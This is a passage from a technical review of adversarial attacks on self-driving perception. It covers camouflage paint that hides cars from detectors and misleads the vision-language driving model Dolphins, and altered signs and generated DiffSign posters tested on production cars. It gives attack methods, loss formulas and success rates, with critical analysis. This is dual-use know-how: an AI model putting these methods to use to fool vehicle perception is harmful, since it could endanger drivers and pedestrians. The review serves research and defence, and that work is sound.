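FCA's final scores in the two tests were similar, 52.6% and 49.8%, but the pattern lowered the score by 37.6 percentage points in one test and 2.7 in the other. The camera angles probably explain much of this difference, though the distances and weather also differed. An AP score for a repainted car therefore means little without the score for normal paint in the same views.

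Liu and colleagues paid more attention to location and distance. They chose 80 places in CARLA's towns, designed the pattern on 60 and tested it on the other 20, so the pattern could not succeed merely by suiting the backgrounds used to design it. They used overcast and sunny weather, each at noon and at dawn or dusk. If they rendered every combination of their settings, the test set has 138,240 images.

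| Work | Distances | Camera angles above horizontal | Step around the car | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 5 to 15 m, 5 steps | 8, from 0° to 60° | 2° | noon, sunset, night, fog, rain |
| Lou and colleagues | 5 to 20 m, 4 steps | 10, from 0° to 90° | 20° | 6 conditions, including fog and darkness |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 to 40 m, 8 steps | 6, from 0° to 50° | 10° | 4 conditions, none with rain or fog |

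At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so a test with a maximum distance of 15 metres cannot show whether the car would detect a stationary vehicle in time to brake gently. Testing at distances up to 40 metres is more useful.

Liu and colleagues mainly report attack success rates, which average 77% to 82% on different groups of detectors and can't be ranked against the AP figures above either. They count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%, so a correct box with 45% confidence counts as a success even though it can still add to AP@0.5.

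### Is there a common test set?

The teams of Liang, Lou and Liu each rendered their own images. Phute and colleagues cite a benchmark for physical attacks, PADetBench (2025), but criticise it for using only fixed viewpoints. Their own system, ALLUDE, combines a newer version of Unreal Engine with a differentiable renderer, and offers 10 scenes, 9 weather conditions and 5 camera paths. They have released the code, along with versions of CARLA's cars and towns that work without CARLA. Other groups can use these to repeat a test exactly, but ALLUDE is a tool for making test sets and does not provide a single standard set of images.

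Phute and colleagues used ALLUDE to retest the published CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA patterns on the Audi E-Tron with the DETR detector. They tried nine weather conditions with a fixed, raised camera, then four other camera paths at noon, three of which involve a moving camera. They also tested a random pattern, which the comparisons by Liang and Lou and their colleagues did not include. The averages below are calculated from Phute and colleagues' results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

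| Paint | Fixed raised camera, nine weather conditions | Four other camera paths, clear noon |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random pattern | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CAMOU | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| FCA | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ALLUDE's own, designed on DETR | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Unusual paint alone can account for much of an attack's apparent success, so the random pattern is an important control. With the fixed camera, it cut the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine weather conditions, including dusk and night. CAMOU did worse than random paint on average. When the camera flew over the car, the random pattern (0.64) also lowered the score more than FCA (0.82) and ALLUDE's own pattern (0.78). Only RAUCA beat random paint by a wide margin throughout the table.

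The fixed-camera results are less precise than they look, because frames from a camera that doesn't move are nearly identical. The detector tends to find the car in all of them or none, and 45 of the 54 scores, including those for normal paint, are exactly 0 or 1. Moving the camera slightly might have changed some of these scores completely.

In a broader test, the group sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. It left out 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. In the other 86, the attack pushed the score below 0.5 in 40 cases, including 4 of 8 cars and 3 of 10 stop signs. It succeeded in 78% of cases with the fixed raised camera but only 20% when the camera flew over the object. Weather made no significant difference, but the group tested each pattern in the weather it was designed for, whereas a real car would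 keep the same paint as the weather changed.

### Tests on toy cars

Most groups that test outside simulation use a model car. Lou and colleagues printed patterns on stickers and put them on a 1:24 model Audi Q5, which is about 20 cm long. They took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern in strong, normal and low light, from 20 to 50 cm away. This is equivalent to photographing a full-size car from about 5 to 12 metres.

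On YOLOv3, their pattern lowered the model car's score from 91.3% with normal paint to 28.4%. The best competitor in their table was ACTIVE, at 32.8%, so their lead was 4.4 points. They report a lead of 6.1 points because they treat a later version of RAUCA as the best competitor, though it did slightly worse than ACTIVE.

The attacks ranked differently on the toy car than in simulation. The pattern by Liang and colleagues had beaten ACTIVE on YOLOv3 in CARLA, but on the toy car it left a score of 56.2%, compared with 32.8% for ACTIVE. (Two tables in the paper list several of the simulated scores under different methods, but ACTIVE is weaker in both.) Lighting explains much of this result, because their pattern left a score of 23.5% in normal light but 81.5% in low light. A few more dark photographs would have made it look much worse.

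Lou and colleagues photographed the toy only from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, so their tests leave out the low views that a following car would have. Liang and colleagues also tested a 1:24 model, from three angles, and found their attack weaker at low angles, as it was in simulation.

Liu and colleagues used a slightly larger 1:18 model car covered with printed film. Their average success rates fell from 77–82% in CARLA to 66–73% on the model. They attribute the drop mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where they photographed the car.

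Tests on a toy car use real printing, real light and a real camera, but the small scale can distort the result in either direction. A sticker 5 mm out of place on a 1:24 model is equivalent to one 12 cm out of place on a real car, so the toy may exaggerate the effect of careless fitting. But a printed sheet that covers a toy in one piece would have to cross door gaps, handles and much larger curved panels on a real vehicle.

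### A full-size Audi and 3D perception

The strongest physical test in this group used a full-size Audi. Lyu and colleagues attacked models that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view, an internal map of the surroundings seen from above. A car's planning system can use this map to locate other vehicles in 3D.

This attack depended on simulation because the group had to render each scene twice, once with the repainted car and once without any car in that place. The program compared the model's internal maps of the two versions and adjusted the paint to make them as similar as possible near the car's position, so that the model would respond as if the space were empty. It ignored the rest of the map because the car occupied only about 3% of it, and the attack had almost no effect when the program compared the whole maps.

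The published patterns for ordinary detectors transferred poorly to these models. When cars had normal paint, the model used to design the attack had an average precision of 0.618 (scored by centre distance, as in nuScenes). FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA lowered this only to between 0.559 and 0.593, while the new pattern lowered it to 0.191. On a smaller version of the same model, which the attacker could not access, the new pattern lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.285.

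The models had been trained on real photographs, such as those in nuScenes, and did much worse on CARLA's images. The group therefore retrained them briefly on 500 simulated samples before the test, so these figures are for models slightly different from those a developer would train on images of real streets.

For the road test, the group stuck the printed pattern onto the Audi and filmed it with six cameras arranged like those of nuScenes. It collected 150 samples each of the car with normal paint, with the new pattern and with an older pattern called CNCA. An attack counted as successful if a model detected the normally painted car but not the camouflaged one. The new pattern succeeded in 49.6% of cases against the model used to design it, and in 42.1% to 64.4% against three others. CNCA succeeded in 29.5% to 42.8% of cases.

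CNCA's results make the new pattern's rates harder to interpret. In simulation, CNCA only lowered the score of the model used to design the attack from 0.618 to 0.567, yet it was counted as successful in 30% of cases on the real car. Some of those successes might have occurred with any unusual paint, or may have come from differences between filming sessions. The scoring rule, which required an intersection over union of 0.5, may also have contributed. If this refers to boxes on the ground, a correctly sized box about 65 cm too far to one side would count as a miss. Testing a random pattern on the same Audi would have helped to separate these causes. The new pattern still beat CNCA on all four models, by 7 to 22 percentage points.

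Lyu and colleagues write that a pattern is designed for one vehicle's shape, and that an attacker would have to compute another for a different class of vehicle. Liu and colleagues see more potential for reuse. They put a pattern designed for an SUV on a simulated sports car and minibus, and published pictures in which it still fooled detectors. These are selected examples without success rates, so it is still unclear how well a pattern works on other vehicles.

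### Models that describe the road in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which can describe a scene and recommend a manoeuvre in ordinary sentences. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on one such model, Dolphins. A program repainted a car in CARLA to make the model's internal description of the image as different as possible from the one for the normally painted car. The attack targeted this internal description because such a model has no single detection score to lower.

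The attack caused wrong answers about planning in 78% of cases, about prediction in 56% and about perception in 28%. A random pattern scored 0% on all three, so unusual paint alone does not explain these results. RAUCA, an attack designed for detectors, scored 14%, 40% and 18%.

The paper's other measure, which compares the wording of answers before and after the attack, is less convincing. The attack lowered average similarity from 1.00 to 0.41, but random paint alone lowered it to 0.60. About two thirds of the change could therefore come from any repainting, and a reworded answer may still recommend the right manoeuvre.

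The camera positions also don't match driving well. The lowest angle was 22.5 degrees, which puts a camera 10 metres away almost 4 metres above the point it is aimed at. The attack was weakest at that angle, even though the group had shown the program three times as many images from there as from each higher angle. A camera in a following car would be much lower. Kong and colleagues report results only for CARLA images and acknowledge that the attack works mainly when the attacker has full access to the model.

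## Do attacks developed on public datasets work on commercial cars?

Some attacks developed on public datasets work on commercial cars, but the results depend heavily on the car and the kind of attack. In tests on four cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car kept a real sign off the driver's display. In a 2025 test on two cars, posters designed to pass for a traffic sign worked in 97% of runs. All these tests used transfer attacks, meaning the researchers designed the signs on surrogate models trained on public data. They then drove past the signs and noted what the car reported.

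### Early tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) extended the DARTS method and trained their classifiers on the speed limit signs in GTSRB. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised only those. They also restricted the adversarial pattern to shades of grey so that it might pass for wear or sun damage.

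The group at first expected fewer than 5% of its signs to work on a real car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical, so it displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television. It photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the clean sign. The group then picked a smaller set by hand and printed it.

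On a test track in Israel, Morgulis and colleagues drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of the car's sign recognition system. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked in almost every lap. They counted an attack as successful if the car reported the wrong speed limit that the attacker intended, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They don't name the car, and they couldn't explain the freeze because they had no access to the system's software.

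As in the DARTS road test, the success rate covers only signs that had passed a screening. For example, if the group printed 30 signs and 12 worked, those 12 would be less than 1% of the original 1,500.

The group counted an attack as a failure if the car didn't react to the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is reasonable. But a car that ignores an altered 50 km/h sign has still missed a real speed limit, which would count as a success in a test of hiding attacks. The 40% therefore can't be compared directly with later results.

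*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* presents FTE, an attack designed on a detector trained on TT100K. The researchers filmed their signs from a vehicle moving at 20 to 30 km/h and ran the video through that detector. The hiding attack succeeded in 96% of frames and the appearing attack in 60%. They then drove a new 2021 car past two 40 km/h signs, one altered to hide it from the car and the other to make the car read it as any other sign. The car normally displayed the speed limit after passing a sign, but it did not display 40 in either test.

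The paper doesn't name this car either. It reports only that the correct limit did not appear, so the second attack may have made the car misread the sign or miss it. The researchers later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once. A single failure is weak evidence, since the cars in the Thatcham tests also got some limits wrong without any attack.

### Four cars and 30 combinations

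Wang and colleagues tested four of these five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which one they left out, or which results belong to which car.

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, FTE, and a 2019 attack called SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing"). None of the original groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from all three. In setups matched to the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE succeeded about as often as the originals (60.5% compared with 63.5% for RP2, and 98.7% compared with 98.8% for FTE), and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often (84.5% compared with 60.5%).

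The group designed each attack once on each of two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The detectors were trained on COCO for stop signs and on ARTS for 25 mph signs. This produced 12 altered signs. The group tested them on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. The car started about 50 metres away, too far to detect even an unaltered sign, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h). The group repeated each combination three times.

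They scored attacks by what the driver saw ("system-level success") rather than by the share of video frames in which a detector failed. A hiding attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limits because all three cars with this function displayed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign.

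| Car and function | Clean sign displayed | Attacks that hid the sign | Kept a detected sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | no |
| Car 2, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | yes |

The two successful attacks, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, each hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The two rates measure different things, because the original papers tested research models rather than what a driver sees.

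The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but never worked on these four cars, while one version of RP2, which had the lowest rate at 18.9%, worked every time on Car 2.

Stored maps can't explain the failures, because no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof. Car 2 may miss some stop signs simply because a patch covers part of them, and the group did not test a plain patch of the same size to rule this out. However, the car still detected four other stop signs altered by the same three methods, so covering part of the sign was probably not enough by itself.

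### How a car keeps a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed so often partly because of what they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that position. Ordinary object tracking also keeps a detection across frames, but typically for no more than 3 seconds.

To test for this, they parked each car and held up a clean sign by the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds. They then removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past where it had been. If a speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed, the car must have stored it. For a stop sign, they checked whether the symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed.

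Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds, but Car 1 never did. The group tested storage only with the car parked, so Car 1 may store signs only while moving.

If a car stores the signs it detects, a hiding attack becomes harder because one correct detection during the approach can defeat it, while an appearing attack becomes easier because one false detection can be enough. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9. A hiding attack must succeed all ten times, so it works in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack fails only if it fails all ten times, which has probability 0.1¹⁰, so it works in nearly every approach. With a success probability of only 0.2 at each chance, it would still work in about 89% of approaches.

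This calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, because the light, the printed pattern and the car's model stay the same throughout an approach. At the other extreme, if all ten attempts in an approach succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing attacks would both work in 90% of approaches.

How a car's memory of signs affects an attack that changes one speed limit into another would depend on which reading the car keeps. The pattern has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, and close to the sign if a later reading replaces it. RP2's graffiti stickers, which mostly failed close up, would suit only a car that keeps its first reading. Wang and colleagues describe both possibilities but did not test this kind of attack.

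### Why an average over frames misleads

Most earlier papers score an attack by averaging its success over video frames. An attack that always works between 15 and 30 metres from the sign, but never closer, would average 50%. On a car that remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, because the car would detect the real sign in the last 15 metres. An appearing attack would always succeed, because the car would have stored the false sign by then.

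To estimate system-level success from video frames, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and calculate

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here h_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the hiding attack works, and a_i is the same share for an appearing attack. The car can detect the sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and needs at least time t to detect and store a sign. It therefore has d/(vt) opportunities to store the sign during the approach, and the exponent is the number of opportunities in each stretch. A car that detects signs from 50 metres, travels at 10 metres a second and needs half a second to store one has ten opportunities, as in the example above.

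The group then filmed printed stop signs outdoors, from up to 30 metres away, and ran the three hiding attacks against research detectors. The table lists the attacks' average success across frames next to the system-level estimate.

| Attack | Frames, model used for design | System level, same model | Frames, six other models | System level, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
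| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE, for example, hid the sign from its own model in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. That farther stretch would be enough for a car that remembers earlier detections to register the sign.

Oddly, RP2 and FTE have higher system-level estimates on the six models they were not designed for, probably because the attacks work better on some of the six than on others. An attack that hides the sign almost completely from one model and hardly at all from the other five could still have an average system-level rate above 15%.

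These estimates depend heavily on t, which is known only to be at most 1 second for the cars with memory. The group averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25 to 35 mph. If a hiding attack works in 90% of frames over the whole 30 metres and the car travels at 25 mph, the formula gives a success rate of 75% when t is 1 second but 0.3% when t is 0.05 seconds. The published averages are therefore better evidence that memory matters than of how often an attack would work on a particular car.

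The formula can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On the model used to design them, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames, but its estimated system-level success was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. On the six other models, the estimates were 12.4% for the hiding version and 64.2% for the appearing version.

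Refining an appearing attack may therefore bring little practical benefit. SIB places a pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this feature to RP2, its average success over frames rose from below 70% to above 80%, but its estimated system-level success rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

Memory may be part of the explanation, but the results for individual cars don't fit it well. Car 1 had no observed memory and still resisted all six altered stop signs. Car 2 had memory, which should have made it harder to hide a sign from it, yet it was the only car on which any attack worked. Both successful attacks must have kept Car 2 from detecting the sign during its whole approach in each of three runs.

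The scoring rule may have helped Car 1. An attack apparently counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any point before passing it. A hiding attack would then have to work throughout the approach, even on a car that does not store detected signs.

The cars' models and training data may matter as much as memory. A carmaker's training images could include many dirty, damaged or partly covered signs, and its camera and detector may differ greatly from those used with COCO or ARTS. Car 2 seems to have been more vulnerable to the two successful attacks than most research models. Wang and colleagues speculate that its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model because new designs take long to reach production cars.

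Differences between the two public datasets could also have affected the results, but the test can't separate them from differences between the signs, because all the stop sign attacks came from models trained on COCO and all the speed limit attacks came from models trained on ARTS. On Car 2, two of the six stop sign attacks worked and none of the six speed limit attacks did. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the 12 attacks, both would have been on stop signs about 23% of the time, so this is little evidence that attacks on stop signs, or attacks designed on COCO, are more dangerous.

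To help separate memory from the other causes, researchers could show a parked car an altered sign for a second at each of several distances and check each time whether the car had stored the sign. If the car detected the sign at nearly every distance, its model must resist the attack, and memory would add little. If it detected the sign at only one or two distances, memory would explain why the attack failed when a car drove all the way up to the sign.

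### How far the four-car results extend

The low speed probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a car needed 1 second to store a sign and an attack had a 90% chance of preventing this each time, the formula would give a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The group chose the speed for safety, but a test at normal speeds on a closed track would be more informative.

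Three runs also leave each combination's result very uncertain. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, because the three runs always agreed. That agreement is reasonable evidence that most of the attacks were not close to succeeding, but it can't rule out a success rate of 10% or 20%. Wang and colleagues note that 30 runs per combination would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison.

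The group had to rebuild the attacks, and small differences from the original designs could affect how well a pattern transfers. FTE was also designed for a 40 km/h sign on TT100K, while this test used American signs. Its failure on four cars therefore doesn't contradict its earlier success on another car, but it suggests that the attack doesn't work on cars in general.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results extend to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all sales by five brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four of them. Different models from one brand may have different cameras or software, and an update can change how a car already on the road behaves.

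### Generated posters that a car reads as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes DiffSign, an attack that produces posters that a detector detects as a traffic sign but people might take for graffiti or an advertisement. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

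DiffSign uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. The attacker might ask for a stop sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word. At each step, the program pastes the picture into a street scene, runs a detector on it and calculates

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(0,\, T - c_j)^2$$

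L_s measures how poorly the picture matches the unusual part of the description, here the ghost. L_d takes the k predicted boxes that best overlap the poster and compares the detector's confidence in the intended sign, c_j, with the threshold T for reporting it. If T is 0.5 and two boxes have confidences of 0.3 and 0.6, L_d is (0.2² + 0)/2 = 0.02. The second box adds nothing because the detector already reports the sign there. The weight λ sets the balance between L_s and L_d.

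To reduce L, the program adjusts the starting noise and one of the diffusion model's text inputs instead of individual pixels. In simulation, pictures generated without L_d fooled the detector less than 1% of the time, so a general resemblance to a sign was not enough to fool it. Leaving out L_s hardly changed the success rate, but the word STOP often reappeared in the pictures.

The diffusion model had learned little about Chinese speed limit signs, and the attack at first worked in only 14.6% of simulated cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers started from a picture of a real sign and replaced its number with something else, such as a robot.

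The attack was designed on YOLOv5 detectors trained on COCO and TT100K, then printed on 60 cm posters. In outdoor video at distances up to 30 metres, the false 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96% of frames by day and night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night.

The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past posters placed in front of the car or off to one side. The posters imitated a 5 km/h limit sign and, in tests of one of the cars, a children crossing sign. The researchers made ten runs in each scenario while a passenger watched the displays, and they moved the car away after each run to clear any sign left in its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs, which would fit 29 successes in 30.

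This is much stronger evidence than a single pass, and it fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier than hiding attacks. But the cars, signs and attack method also differed from those in Wang and colleagues' test, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure the effect of memory. The paper also doesn't report testing these cars with an earlier attack, or with a similar poster generated without L_d. The posters may have kept much of a real sign's shape and border, and either car might have recognized a cruder imitation as a sign.

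One of the two cars didn't recognise stop signs, and the researchers didn't test false stop signs on the other. They still suggest that memory could raise the false stop sign's success rate to 100%, even at night. That may be right for a car like Car 2, but Car 1 did not keep stop signs in memory.

A false sign on the display also may not make a car brake. In a CARLA simulation with ten runs per attack, DiffSign's false stop sign made the car stop every time, while SIB and an earlier attack with generated images never did. The researchers say the car detected the older patterns too late to react. One brief detection may therefore be enough to put a sign on the display, but the car is likely to stop unnecessarily only if it detects the sign early.

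DiffSign's pictures fooled people less often than they fooled the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine signs. However, only 41% thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find such a poster strange.

Existing defences did not reliably stop the attack. The strongest of three programs that search for patches reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another defence, which compares a picture's apparent meaning with the detector's answer, caught the pictures without text but missed those with text.

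### What the manufacturers were told

Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars, including the two attacks that worked on Car 2. Under an agreement with the companies, they listed five possible models instead of naming the four they tested. They don't quote any reply or say whether Car 2's maker has changed its system. The DiffSign researchers also hid the brands in their photographs, citing responsible disclosure.

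Not naming the tested car models protects drivers while a weakness remains, because attackers can't look up which cars to target. But other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same models, and owners can't find out whether their car was affected or whether an update has fixed the problem.
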